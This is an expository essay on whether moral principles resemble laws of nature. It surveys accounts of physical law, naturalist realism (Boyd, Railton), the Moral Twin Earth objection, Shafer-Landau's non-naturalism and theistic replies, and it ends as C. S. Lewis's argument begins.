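# Is universal morality like physical law? The comparison and its critics

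## What is being compared: laws of nature and moral laws

A law of nature is a general principle about how the physical world behaves. The usual example is Newton's law of gravitation, according to which any two bodies with mass attract each other. This holds on Earth and in other galaxies, and it held before people existed. A moral law is a general moral principle, such as "killing is wrong", that holds for every agent, meaning anyone who can act for reasons. Some philosophers think moral laws are much like laws of nature. On their view, killing would be wrong even in a society whose members all approved of it, and those members would be mistaken, much as people who thought the Earth was flat were mistaken. Other philosophers think the likeness is superficial, or that there are no moral laws at all. The dispute belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what morality is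 and whether moral claims can be true, rather than which acts are right.

Bhogal's *Moral Necessitism and Scientific Contingentism* illustrates the likeness with two examples. Hewan throws a ball at a window and breaks it. If she had thrown it less hard, the window would not have broken, but the laws of physics would have been the same. Margot punches Kosta, which is wrong. If she had punched him in a professional wrestling match, it might have been acceptable, but the same moral principles would have applied. In both cases the particular facts could easily have been different, but the underlying principles could not.

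Defenders of the comparison want moral laws to share four features with physical ones. Physical laws hold everywhere and always. They are general, in that they concern kinds of thing (electrons, copper, bodies with mass) and mention no particular person or place. They do not depend on human opinion. They also support claims about what would have happened in circumstances that never occurred.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* gives five conditions that both main schools of thought about physical laws accept. A law is a factual truth rather than a logical one, is true at every time and place, contains no proper names, is universal or statistical, and has a conditional form ("if anything is pure copper, it conducts electricity"). "Killing is wrong" fits most of these conditions. It contains no proper names, and it has the conditional form: if an act is a killing, it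 is wrong. The difficulty is whether it is a factual truth, and much of the debate between defenders and critics of the comparison concerns that question.

Claims about what would have happened separate laws from accidents. Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, imagines a pocket in which every coin is silver. It does not follow that some other coin would have been silver had it been in that pocket. But if the sun had one more planet, that planet would have an elliptical orbit because of the laws of mechanics. Morality has the same contrast. Suppose that every act a certain parliament banned in 1850 really was wrong. It does not follow that whistling would have been wrong if the parliament had banned that too. But defenders of moral laws say that slavery would still be wrong if it had survived everywhere on Earth into the present century.

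### Four words that people confuse

Writers on the subject often use "universal", "absolute", "exceptionless" and "mind-independent" as if they meant the same thing. "Absolute" causes the most confusion. In *Answering Moral Skepticism*, Kagan calls a morality absolute if it does not vary between societies or periods. Indian Hills Community College's course *Introduction to Ethical Conflicts* reserves "moral absolutism" for the stronger view that moral principles have no exceptions and that nothing can override them. Someone can therefore accept Kagan's kind of absolute morality and still think that a lie is sometimes justified. The table gives one meaning for each word.

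| Word | Meaning | Moral example | Physical example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal | Applies to every agent (in physics, every object of the relevant kind) at every place and time | "Killing is wrong", as a rule for Roman senators and modern nurses alike | Any two masses attract, in any galaxy |
| Absolute | Not relative to any culture or standpoint | Torture for fun is wrong, and not just wrong by one society's code | Light in a vacuum has the same speed for every observer in steady motion |
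| Exceptionless | No other consideration can outweigh it (in physics, no other factor can upset it) | "Never lie", even when a lie would save a life | No signal travels faster than light, whatever else is going on |
| Mind-independent | True whatever anyone believes, wants or feels about it | Slavery was wrong even where everyone approved of it | Copper conducted electricity before anyone knew that it did |

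A principle can have one of these features and lack another. Physics, for example, contains truths that are mind-independent but not absolute. Harman points out in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing* that two events far enough apart can be simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference, meaning a state of motion from which one measures. But nobody's opinion determines which events are simultaneous in a given frame. Harman thinks that right and wrong are relative to moral frameworks in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* also warns against confusing relativism with the view that moral facts depend on minds.

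A moral principle is universal if it applies to everyone, and absolute if its truth is not relative to anything. Harman's example shows how a principle can be universal without being absolute. Jack has a vegetarian moral framework and Jill does not, so "Eating meat is wrong" is true relative to Jack's framework and false relative to Jill's. But Jack's framework may well forbid everyone, including Jill, to eat meat.

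A principle can be universal and absolute while depending on a mind. Suppose that an act is wrong if and only if a perfectly informed and impartial observer would disapprove of it. This standard would apply to everyone and would not vary between cultures, but no act would be wrong without the observer's disapproval.

Whether a duty has exceptions is also a separate question from whether it binds everyone. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch but comes across a road accident should stop and help. The promise still counts, and the friend is owed an explanation, but the need of the injured outweighs it. W. D. Ross called this kind of duty a prima facie duty. Philosophers now usually call it a pro tanto duty, meaning one that counts in favour of an act but that other considerations can outweigh. Such a duty may still bind every agent at every time. A monastic order, meanwhile,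 may have a rule that allows no exceptions but binds only its own monks.

Pro tanto duties are compatible with the comparison to physics, because many principles that scientists call laws have the same character. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, unless someone is hammering on the ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* uses this example and also reports Nancy Cartwright's argument that the same is true of gravitation, because the force between two electrically charged bodies is not what Newton's formula for gravity alone would give. Philosophers say that such laws hold *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". Frederick (2014), in *Moral Laws, Laws of Nature and Dispositions*, bases the analogy on these laws. Robinson, in *Moral Principles Are Not Moral Laws*, rejects the analogy as an explanation of moral obligation but agrees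 that most moral laws hold only ceteris paribus. The familiar remark that it is sometimes right to lie is therefore an objection to an exceptionless morality, but not to a universal one.

### One lawgiver, two kinds of law

"Law of nature" was long a moral term. Aristotle used it in the *Rhetoric* for a natural justice that binds all people, even those who have no agreement with each other. *The Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Law* (Oderberg, 2020) opens with this passage. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes still used the term for a rule, discovered by reason, that forbids a man to destroy his own life.

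The physical use of the phrase became common in the same century, and these laws too were attributed to God. *Humean Laws and Explanation* (Loewer 2019) traces this use to the theology of Descartes, Newton and their contemporaries, who thought of laws as mathematical principles that describe how God governs the motions of passive matter. Because the laws came from God, these thinkers expected them to be simple, eternal and without exception. Richard Cumberland's 1672 treatise on the laws of nature contains both uses. It is about politics and duty, but *The (Dis)Analogy Between Societal and Scientific Laws* (Angelou) notes that it also mentions the "natural laws" of motion that God impressed on bodies. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu held that God had imposed physical laws on nature much as He imposed moral laws on human beings, except that human beings could break theirs. Critics of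 the comparison still emphasize this difference.

There is no agreed date for the separation. "Natural law" remained a term in ethics and jurisprudence, while "law of nature" became a term in the sciences. By the twentieth century nearly all scientists and philosophers had dropped God from their accounts of physical law, but they kept the list of features, and many still spoke of laws as governing. Loewer asks what sense anyone can make of laws that govern without God. People usually put that question to believers in moral law, but it applies to physics too.

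### Three accounts of F = ma

Newton's second law, F = ma, equates the force on a body with its mass multiplied by its acceleration. A force of 10 newtons accelerates a 2-kilogram trolley at 5 metres per second squared. Relativity and quantum mechanics have since replaced Newton's physics, but philosophers still use the law as an example because it is easy to state. If every body in the universe conformed to F = ma, what would make this a law rather than an enormous coincidence?

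Hildebrand's *Laws of Nature* uses two examples to show how a law differs from a statement that only happens to be true everywhere. No solid sphere of gold or of uranium-235 has a radius of a kilometre or more. Presumably this is true of both metals throughout the universe, past and future. But a uranium sphere that large is impossible, because it would blow up long before it reached that size, while nothing about gold prevents a sphere that large.

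The best-system account, which David Lewis developed, starts from everything that ever happens and considers the ways to describe it. A list of every event would be as informative as possible but extremely long, while "things exist" is short but nearly useless. Between these extremes are systems with a few equations from which a vast number of facts follow. The laws of nature are the generalizations in whichever true system best balances simplicity and information. F = ma is a law because it adds enough information to that system to justify the added complexity. The statement about uranium is also a law, since it follows from quantum theory, which the best system would arguably include. The statement about gold is not, because it would have to be added separately and would contribute little information. On this account, F = ma summarizes innumerable facts, including the trolley's acceleration,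 but does not make the trolley accelerate.

On the governing account, by contrast, F = ma is something over and above trolleys and pushes, and events conform to it because it is a law. Hildebrand compares this to a video game whose players study a simulated world and try to work out its physics. The program imposes the regularities they see on their screens. Supporters of this account disagree about how laws govern. Chen takes laws to be basic facts that limit what is physically possible, so F = ma excludes any path on which the trolley's acceleration does not match the force. For Tim Maudlin, laws produce later states of the world from earlier ones, and for David Armstrong, they are relations between properties.

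A third group of philosophers thinks the regularity comes from the trolley itself. Part of having mass is responding to forces in just this way, so F = ma follows from the nature of mass, and no separate law is needed to govern bodies. *The metaphysics of laws* (2014) states that there is mass if and only if a particular law holds, whether or not physicists have identified that law correctly. Bhogal points out that nothing would then have mass in a world where bodies appeared to obey F = 2ma. Those bodies would have some other property that resembles mass. This makes F = ma metaphysically necessary, meaning true in every way the world could have been. Most supporters of the other two accounts think the world could have had different laws.

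Philosophers on all sides can accept the same list of equations and disagree only about what makes them laws, so experiment will not settle the matter. A few, including Bas van Fraassen, think there are no laws of nature at all. Even the features on which the comparison with morality rests are disputed. Chen allows that a statement about one moment, that the universe began in a state of very low entropy (roughly, very high order), may be a fundamental law, although the Internet Encyclopedia's conditions would exclude it. Mind-independence is also open to question. If the laws are whatever the best summary contains, and human beings supply the standards for "best", then the laws may depend partly on human beings. Lewis saw this problem and hoped the world was such that one system would come out far ahead on any reasonable standard. Chen replies that a governing account does not depend on this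 hope.

What it means to say that moral laws are like physical laws therefore depends on which account of physical law one accepts. It could mean that moral laws sum up the particular moral facts, that they help make particular acts wrong, or that killing is wrong by its nature. A critic who objects that nothing makes moral laws hold assumes that something makes physical laws hold, which supporters of the best-system account deny.

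### Positions in metaethics

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true and that their truth is mind-independent, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* treats the second claim as an addition that only some accounts make. Realists disagree about what moral facts are. Naturalist realists think they are part of the natural world that the sciences study, and might identify the goodness of a life with facts about health, friendship and the satisfaction of needs. Non-naturalist realists think moral facts are of their own kind and that no science studies them. "Natural" is hard to define in this dispute. Stamatiadis-Bréhier (2022), in *Nomic moral naturalness*, proposes that a property is natural if and only if it falls within the scope of a natural law, where natural laws are those that belong to a network with the laws of physics. If that is right, distinguishing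 the two kinds of realism requires some idea of what a law of nature is.

Salinger's *Moral laws and moral worth* compares the views of some non-naturalists who think that moral laws help explain why particular acts are wrong. The kind of explanation they have in mind is grounding, in which one fact holds because of another without being caused by it. A gas has its temperature, for instance, because of the motion of its molecules. The philosopher Selim Berker observes that the question whether morality is mind-dependent is also about grounding. Is cruelty wrong because people disapprove of it, or for some reason that has nothing to do with their disapproval?

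Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to state facts, but think that none of them does. They think "Killing is wrong" fails in the same way as a sincere statement about the wishes of Zeus. Non-cognitivists deny that moral claims are meant to state facts. They think calling an act wrong expresses an attitude towards it, or does something similar.

Constructivists hold that moral truths exist but depend on what agents would accept under some procedure, or on what agency itself requires. In one well-known version, the moral principles are those people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Many readers consider Kant's moral law constructivist too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism counts constructivism as a rival of realism because, on the constructivist view, moral truths exist but not objectively. A constructivist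 morality can still be universal and absolute if every agent who followed the procedure would arrive at the same principles. Relativists think that no single set of principles holds for everyone and that an act is right or wrong only in relation to a moral framework.

Callender (2023), in *Humean Laws of Nature*, matches several of these positions with positions about physics. Error theory corresponds to the view that there are no laws of nature. Emotivism, an early form of non-cognitivism, corresponds to projectivism, the view that people who call a generalization a law are expressing an attitude towards it, such as a readiness to rely on it in prediction. Non-naturalist realism corresponds to the governing account. The theory that an act is wrong when an ideal observer would disapprove of it corresponds to the best-system account, because both appeal to what a fully informed judge would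 conclude from standards that people already use. Callender thinks that in both fields the positions have become harder to classify and the distinction between realism and its rivals less clear. A philosopher who holds a position in one field need not hold its counterpart in the other, and may think that F = ma is only a very good summary but that "killing is wrong" governs, or the reverse.

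## Naturalist realism: moral facts as part of the natural world

If moral facts belong to the natural world, people should be able to discover them in roughly the way they discover facts about health or the economy. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, makes the best-known case for this view. He starts from scientific realism, the view that scientific theories describe a reality largely independent of what anyone thinks, and that ordinary scientific methods give approximate knowledge of it. His moral realism likewise holds that ordinary moral reasoning, combined with ordinary factual reasoning, is often a reliable way to discover moral truths. Moral realism alone does not require this claim, since a realist could think that some moral truths are undiscoverable.

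In moral reasoning, a person compares her general principles with her judgments about particular cases and, where they clash, adjusts one or the other until they fit. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Because the process starts from beliefs she already has, it does not look much like discovery, and may seem only to make the views she was raised with more consistent.

Boyd replies that scientists also start from theories they already hold. They use those theories to design experiments, judge which instruments to trust and decide which new hypotheses to test, and they then use the results to correct the theories and improve the instruments. This works, he thinks, only because the starting theories were close enough to the truth in the right respects. Seventeenth-century chemists who believed that matter consists of tiny particles were wrong about almost everything else, but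 that one correct belief was enough to lead to fruitful research. So the use of reflective equilibrium in ethics does not show that people invent morality. It leaves open whether their starting beliefs were close enough to the truth, which depends on what goodness is.

### Goodness as a cluster of properties

Water is H2O, but nobody could have learned this by reflecting on the meaning of the word "water". Boyd thinks that "good" also has a definition that only investigation can reveal. This gives naturalists an answer to G. E. Moore, who argued that defining goodness as pleasure, for example, fails because a person who understands both words can still sensibly ask whether pleasure is good. A person who understands the word "water" can also sensibly ask whether water is H2O, so a definition can be correct even when people can sensibly question it.

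Many scientific kinds can't be defined by a simple formula in the way water can be defined as H2O. A healthy person sleeps well, resists infection and has a strong heart. Each of these helps sustain the others, and someone can lack one and still be fairly healthy. The members of a biological species share many features of body and behaviour, and interbreeding helps keep those features together, although no animal needs to have them all. Boyd calls such kinds homeostatic property clusters, after the processes by which a body keeps itself stable. The properties in a cluster occur together because each makes the others more likely, or because some underlying mechanism maintains them, or both. These kinds have blurred edges. New species arise through intermediate populations, so a biologist who drew a sharp line between the old species and the new one would misrepresent what happened.

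On this proposal, goodness is a cluster of the same sort. Human beings have certain needs, and which ones they have is an empirical question. Boyd suggests that, besides physical and medical needs, they include love and friendship, cooperation with others, control over one's own life, intellectual and artistic expression, and recreation. In moderation, the goods that satisfy these needs support each other. Some social arrangements help hold them together, probably including mutual respect, political democracy, egalitarian relations, rules of courtesy and access to education. An act, a policy or a character trait is morally good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens whatever holds them together. The theory is not a form of egoism, because meeting one person's needs tends to help meet other people's.

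Boyd compares moral practice to designing a car. Economy, performance, comfort and durability conflict if a designer pushes any of them too far, but a good design balances them, and better engineering allows more of each. Some conflicts between human goods may have no resolution, and he expects the moral question in those cases to have no determinate answer, much as there may be no answer to whether a population intermediate between an old species and a new one belongs to the old one.

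This is a form of consequentialism, the view that the moral quality of acts depends on their results. Boyd offers it as a worked example and thinks that supporters of other moral theories could defend realism in a similar way. He claims only to have made moral realism plausible, and he acknowledges that his case rests on optimistic assumptions about how compatible human goods are. If freedom and friendship, for example, undermined each other under every possible social arrangement, "good" might not refer to any single cluster. This is a serious risk for the theory, but scientific hypotheses face the same kind of risk.

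### What the word "good" refers to

Even if the cluster exists, "good" might not be a word for it. Boyd relies on a causal theory of reference to argue that it is. People used the word "water" for H2O long before anyone knew chemistry, because H2O was what they drank and washed in, and most of what they said about water was roughly true of H2O. Boyd thinks a term refers to a property when causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. The property then "regulates" the use of the term. The mechanisms include ways of recognizing easy cases, the teaching of roughly true beliefs, and deference to experts.

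"Good" refers to the cluster only if human needs have shaped what people call good. Boyd thinks they have, because people can tell fairly well what they and others need, an ability he explains by evolution. He concludes that moral knowledge is easier to explain than chemical knowledge, because the early guess that matter consists of particles was largely luck.

A term can refer to something even if its users are badly mistaken about it. Physicists who followed Newton were wrong about the structure of space and time, but they were still talking about mass. Most people have probably believed that morality comes from God. On Boyd's theory this is an important error, but biologists before Darwin also credited God with the design of animals and still learned a great deal of anatomy. Lenman (2013), in *Science, Ethics and Observation*, points out that this gives the naturalist an advantage, because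 people with rival moral outlooks can disagree about the same thing instead of talking about different things.

Class interest is a harder problem. In the sixteenth century many people accepted that kings had a divine right to rule, and the well-being of kings and aristocrats seems to have regulated that use of the word "right". Boyd accepts this origin, but he argues that the doctrine was useful to kings only because talk of rights had, in other contexts, a real connection with the needs of ordinary people. This explains well why the doctrine worked, but it shows only that human needs were one influence on moral language. Boyd's theory also requires that the use of "good" give people access to the cluster and not to something else.

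If the theory is right, moral knowledge can grow as people correct their mistakes, and social changes serve as experiments. People could not learn much about the human need for art until some societies had enough leisure to produce it. They also could not understand what democracy contributes to human life until the first limited democracies existed, and Boyd thinks that only then could they see how deeply wrong slavery was. He holds that observation plays the same role in ethics as in science. More recently, the neuroscientist Sam Harris has argued for a science of morality based on well-being.

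### Real interests and social unrest

Nicholas Sturgeon had argued that moral facts help explain events. In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) adds a mechanism by which moral facts might cause people to correct their beliefs. He starts with what is good for a single person.

Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete information and perfect reasoning, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place. The answer is clear liquids, so drinking them is in Lonnie's real interest. The state of Lonnie's body and his circumstances make this true, and Lonnie-Plus only recognizes it.

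Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. He then buys some 7-Up because he recognizes a sign in a shop window, drinks several bottles, and wakes the next morning feeling much better. Over many trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill in this way, although he may never learn about dehydration. His interests have changed his wants by affecting how he feels. Another traveller, Tad, wants clear liquids from the start and recovers sooner. Their beliefs about what is good for them would not explain the difference, since Lonnie might be convinced that he needs milk.

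Railton then extends the idea to right and wrong. A practice is morally right to the extent that it is rational from a social point of view, meaning that people would approve of it if they had full information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. A society that disregards some group's interests is in a position like Lonnie's. It may suffer from alienation, low morale and declining respect for authority even while all its members believe it is just. If the group gains resources, or repression weakens, its members can press for change, and the society's norms may move closer to the impartial standard. Railton's examples include rebellions against the feudal estates and campaigns for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining.

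He finds three patterns in history that fit this theory. Moral concern has spread from the tribe to the nation and then to the whole species. People have come to justify moral principles more by their effects on human interests and less by divine command or codes of honour. Norms such as the prohibitions on aggression, theft and promise-breaking approached the impartial standard earliest, in areas where nearly everyone has similar interests and can harm everyone else. Progress was slower on slavery, caste and the inequality of the sexes, where one side had most of the power.

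Railton calls his history sketchy and one-sided, and he does not think that progress is inevitable. Slavery on New World plantations, for example, began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. Another difficulty is that the mechanism responds to pressure, and some groups with interests, such as children and future generations, cannot exert any. Railton answers that other people come to identify with them, but he says little about how this happens. To the extent that social norms respond to a group's power to cause trouble, historical change is weak evidence that the norms respond to moral facts.

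Someone could also accept the whole history and still ask whether the practice that is rational from the social point of view is right. Railton admits that no definition can rule this question out. He presents his own definition as a proposal, to be judged by how well it fits what people use moral words for and how much the resulting theories explain.

### Moral laws connected with the laws of physics

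Stamatiadis-Bréhier supports the definition that relies on a network of laws including those of physics by raising objections to three alternatives. If only the properties in physics were natural, naturalist realism would be false from the outset, because physicists do not study goodness. A broader definition could include every property that the empirical sciences study, but it would need an independent account of what makes a science empirical. A third definition, which calls a property natural if people learn about it through experience, fails to exclude the supernatural. If angels existed and moved things about, people could learn about them through experience, but angels would still be supernatural.

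The Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, shows how a law can belong to the network of natural laws. With a few extra assumptions, physicists can derive it from the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Stamatiadis-Bréhier thinks naturalists should regard moral laws in a similar way. On Boyd's theory, for example, something is good if and only if, and because, it brings about the satisfaction of an important human need. If this law is natural, it depends on how the rest of the network is organized, whereas a non-natural moral law would not. The law need not be strictly derivable from physics, and what the dependence consists in will vary with one's account of physical laws.

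This makes clear what the two kinds of realist disagree about, but it does not show which of them is right. Human needs certainly depend on biology, and therefore on physics. Creatures that did not breathe would not need air. A non-naturalist can accept this and still think that no physical law has anything to do with the further principle that meeting needs is good. Nobody has derived that principle the way the gas law has been derived. Boyd can reply that if "good" refers to the cluster, then goodness is the cluster, just as water is H2O, and there is no further principle to derive. But then the case for naturalism depends heavily on his theory of reference.

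### Whether the moral law binds agents who are not human

If Boyd is right that goodness is a cluster of human goods, the moral law is universal in one sense. Whether an act satisfies or frustrates human needs does not depend on where it happens or who does it. If a Martian poisons a city's water supply, the act is bad, whatever Martians think of it. But the Martian may have no reason to care. Boyd accepts that nonhuman thinkers could understand all the facts about moral goodness and be completely indifferent to them. He thinks that even a human being like this is logically possible, though such a person would probably be a poor judge of moral facts. Most people rely on sympathy both to recognize how others are faring and to care about it, so someone without sympathy would usually do both badly.

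Railton, who holds that morality can be "objective without being cosmic", separates the question of whether a moral requirement applies to someone from the question of whether that person has a reason to comply. David Hume described a "sensible knave" who cheats and steals whenever it pays. In Railton's version, the knave agrees that his attitude is unjust and asks why that should matter to him. He understands the word "unjust", and his unusual desires do not exempt him from justice. Railton draws a comparison with logic, where if two of a person's beliefs about some trivial matter contradict each other, at least one is false, even if the person has no good reason to spend time finding out which.

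Many philosophers think that a moral law should also give every rational agent a reason to act, whatever that agent wants. Railton doubts that anything can do this. The comparison with physics does not clearly favour his critics, since the law of gravitation gives nobody a reason to do anything. Railton also thinks that no single set of norms will suit every society, although the standard for judging them is general. Similarly, an astronaut weighs less on the Moon than on the Earth under the same law of gravitation.

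It is less clear whose needs count. A Martian's thirst is not a human need, so on Boyd's definition relieving it is good only if doing so promotes human goods. Railton's standard counts the interests of everyone affected, without restricting them to humans. He could therefore include Martians and animals more easily than Boyd could, although he describes the value he means as human value, which exists only because humans do.

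In an addendum to his essay, Boyd compares the cluster that defines goodness to a species, which has a history and can change its characteristic features while remaining the same species. The comparison brings out another difference between his moral law and laws of physics, which are usually required to contain no proper names. A truth about horses holds for horses everywhere, but it concerns one line of descent on one planet. If goodness is tied to human beings in the same way, "meeting human needs is good" is more like a truth about horses than a truth about copper.

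### Moral Twin Earth

Other populations might have a word that works much as "good" does. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. When its inhabitants say "water", they refer to XYZ. If one of them says "Water is not H2O", this does not contradict chemists on Earth, because the word means something different there.

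Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons introduced a moral counterpart, Moral Twin Earth, in papers of 1991 and 1992. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, tell much the same story about Martians. They grant for the sake of argument, though they do not believe it, that all human beings would arrive at one moral theory if they reasoned ideally. In the story, that theory is consequentialist, and the properties it describes regulate how humans use "good" and "right". The Martians have institutions like ours and also use moral words, but the properties that regulate their use of those words are the ones described by a deontological theory, on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. If the Martians reasoned ideally, they would arrive at that theory and never at the human one.

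Suppose a human says that it would be right to break a certain promise because more people would benefit, and a Martian says that it would be wrong. If Boyd is correct about reference, they are talking about different properties, so both statements can be true, and translating the Martian word as "wrong" would be a mistake. Horgan and Timmons think this cannot be correct. If the two peoples met, learned each other's languages and lived alongside each other, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words do not refer to whatever properties regulate their use, and that a realist who says they do has become a relativist.

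The same may happen among human beings. Putnam and Robert Nozick disagreed about whether government spending on welfare is morally permissible, and Horgan and Timmons doubt that further reflection would have led them to agree. If different properties regulated the two men's use of "permissible", it would follow that they did not disagree at all. The problem remains even if moral words refer to whatever fits the truisms that everyone accepts, such as that nobody ought to do what is wrong. Humans and Martians share these truisms, but the truisms are too general to pick out one property.

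A naturalist can question whether the story is coherent. Boyd holds that we recognize moral words in other languages by their use in discussions of human goods and harms. If the Martian word had nothing to do with anyone's well-being, no translator would choose "good" for it. If it does concern well-being, perhaps the same property regulates both words, and one side has false beliefs about it. But Horgan and Timmons stipulate that the regulating properties differ, and this seems possible. A deontological theory says a lot about harm, so translators would still have reason to choose "good". The reply gives some reason to think such cases are rarer than they appear, but it doesn't show that they are impossible.

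Another reply is to distrust our reactions to the story. Horgan and Timmons themselves treat intuitions about meaning as evidence that other evidence can outweigh. Boyd thinks that moral intuitions, like a physicist's hunches, are worth something only because long experience has trained them, and nobody has experience with Martians. This reply is less convincing for Putnam and Nozick, whose dispute looks like an ordinary disagreement. Lenman suggests that the point of normative concepts is to negotiate conflicts over what to do. In that case, translators might match two words because they serve the same purpose, even if they refer to different properties. A naturalist could then say that the human and the Martian disagree about whether to break the promise even though each has said something true, but moral facts would not settle their disagreement.

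Boyd considers what would follow if something like this were true of human beings. Human goods might hold together in two or more stable arrangements, each neglecting some goods that another protects, and many hard moral disputes might arise because people confuse these arrangements. "Good" would then refer partly to each cluster of goods, much as Newton's word "mass" referred partly to each of two quantities that relativity distinguishes. Boyd concedes that this would refute moral realism as he defines it, but he denies that morality would then be an invention, because the facts about each cluster would not depend on anyone's opinion of them.

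He is right about that. Similarly, the existence of XYZ would not make chemistry a matter of opinion. But moral truth would no longer be absolute, since an act could be right in the human sense and wrong in the Martian one. Chemists from Earth and Twin Earth would have nothing left to argue about once they had distinguished the two liquids, whereas a human and a Martian who agreed on every fact about both kinds of rightness would still have to decide whether to break the promise.

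## Non-naturalist realism: moral laws as further basic laws, with or without a lawgiver

Non-naturalist realists think the human and the Martian have yet to find out whether it really is right to break the promise. They think the principles that determine the answer are as basic as the laws of physics.

In *Robustness in Moral Reality*, Ingram (2016) says the view also holds that moral properties differ from any properties that purely descriptive words pick out, and that they have authority over people whatever those people want. Ingram thinks the best version of the view starts from fundamental moral norms that hold in every possible world. Many other norms, such as a rule about driving on the left, hold only in certain circumstances.

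In *Russ Shafer-Landau on the Reality of Morality*, the physicist Sean Carroll asked Shafer-Landau, one of the leading defenders of non-naturalist realism, why anyone should believe it. Shafer-Landau's first reason is that nobody's say-so can make an act right. If morality were whatever a society endorsed after reflection, a society that reflected and still endorsed slavery would be correct. His second reason concerns morality's authority. If morality were only a society's code, a woman in an intolerant society who thinks that all human beings are moral equals could fairly ask why she should follow it, and the only answer might be that she would otherwise go to prison. Shafer-Landau wants a morality that gives people reasons even when it does not suit their interests or wishes. Boyd and Railton accept that some agents may have no reason to do what is right, so on this point non-naturalism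 offers something their theories do not.

Shafer-Landau thinks that moral facts depend on natural ones. Two situations that are alike in every non-moral respect must also be alike morally, and a wrong act is always wrong because of some natural feature, such as the pain it causes. But he thinks that someone could describe every atom involved in an act of cruelty and still leave out its wrongness. When Carroll asked why anyone should add moral facts to a world that physics already describes completely, Shafer-Landau denied that the sciences can explain every truth, and pointed out that no science could confirm that they can. This is a good answer to people who claim that the sciences explain everything, but others may simply want a reason to believe in moral laws as well as physical ones. J. L. Mackie thought moral facts too strange to believe in, while David Enoch argues that people cannot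 deliberate without assuming them. Bengson, Shafer-Landau and Cuneo (2024) develop the view at greatest length in *The Moral Universe*.

### Laws that nobody made

Many people assume that a moral law would have to come from God. An atheist who agrees can argue that morality is not objective, because it would be objective only if God existed. Shafer-Landau answers this argument in *Whatever Happened to Good and Evil?*, and the Christian website Moral Apologetics discusses his answer at length in *Response to Chapter 15 of Russ Shafer-Landau's book*. He thinks people tie objective morality to God because they believe that every law needs a lawmaker. But atheists already believe in laws of physics and chemistry that nobody made, so they should give up that belief. He thinks this leaves them no reason to suppose that moral laws need God.

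This removes one objection to moral laws but does not show that there are any. Moral Apologetics doubts that many atheists hold the objection in such a simple form. An atheist might instead think that moral properties would be odd in a purely physical world, or that people cannot have obligations if physical causes determine everything they do.

The strength of the argument also depends on what a physical law is. On the best-system account, F = ma needs no author because it only summarizes what happens. This is little help to Shafer-Landau, since a moral law does not summarize how people behave. It might summarize which acts are right and wrong, but then it would not make them so. The governing account suits him better. If F = ma constrains events although nobody decreed it, a moral law could also govern without a lawgiver.

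Theists reply that moral laws differ from physical laws because they concern what people ought to do. A description of falling bodies is correct if bodies do fall that way, whether or not anyone issues it, but a command needs someone to give it. If the wind happened to carve the words "keep out" into a sand dune, someone who walked across it would not be disobeying anyone. So if moral laws are commands, they need an author with the authority to issue them, whether or not physical laws do. Moral Apologetics adds that the laws of physics could probably have been different, but torturing children for fun could not have been acceptable.

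Shafer-Landau answers that the laws of logic and rationality also concern what people ought to do, and nobody made those either. Someone who believes that all whales are mammals, and that the animal in front of her is a whale, ought not to believe that it is a fish. She would be making a mistake even if nobody had told her to be consistent. This comparison helps him more than the one with physics because it gives an example of an "ought" that is not a command.

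Moral Apologetics objects that people who make a logical mistake despite trying their best may feel embarrassed but not guilty. Guilt suggests that people are answerable to someone, not just to impersonal principles. Guilt does usually involve another person, but that person is often the victim. A man who has stolen from his friend feels guilty towards the friend, and explaining this does not require a lawgiver.

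A divine author would also raise a problem from Plato's *Euthyphro*. If killing is wrong only because God forbade it, God could have commanded it, and then it would have been right. If God forbade it because it was already wrong, its wrongness does not come from God. Shafer-Landau rejects the theory that God's commands make acts right or wrong. Moral Apologetics replies that he has refuted only the simplest form of theistic ethics. Many theists hold instead that goodness is part of God's nature, so God could never have commanded cruelty.

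In *Moral Realism and Arbitrariness* (2005), Jason Kawall argues that realists face much the same problem of arbitrariness as those who ground morality in God's commands. Shafer-Landau holds that the fundamental principles of ethics are simply true, with nothing that makes them so. But if it would be arbitrary to obey a God who had no reason for his commands, it seems equally arbitrary to obey principles that have no explanation. Kawall imagines an exasperated realist replying that nobody can explain the basic laws of physics either, and inviting anyone who doubts those laws to step in front of a speeding bus.

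Kawall thinks this answer fails because nobody has a choice about obeying physics. If people could choose to live under cartoon physics, in which a man who walks off a cliff does not fall until he looks down, they would want to know what was better about ordinary physics. People do have a choice about morality, since they can always follow a code slightly different from the true one. The realist can reply that moral laws are partly about what people have reason to do, so anyone the laws apply to already has a reason to follow them. A critic can answer that the rival code could come with its own "reasons". The realist then has to insist that only some of these reasons are genuine, and the comparison with physics doesn't support that.

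### C. S. Lewis and the mind behind the law

The novelist C. S. Lewis (not the David Lewis of the best-system account) argued in *Right and Wrong as a Clue to the Meaning of the Universe* that the moral law is evidence of a mind behind the universe. These chapters, which began as radio talks, open *Mere Christianity*. Lewis starts with how people quarrel. When someone says "That's my seat, I was there first", the other person rarely rejects the standard and usually offers an excuse, so both seem to accept the same rule of fair play. They can break this rule but not the law of gravitation, since a man left unsupported in mid-air has no more choice about falling than a stone has.

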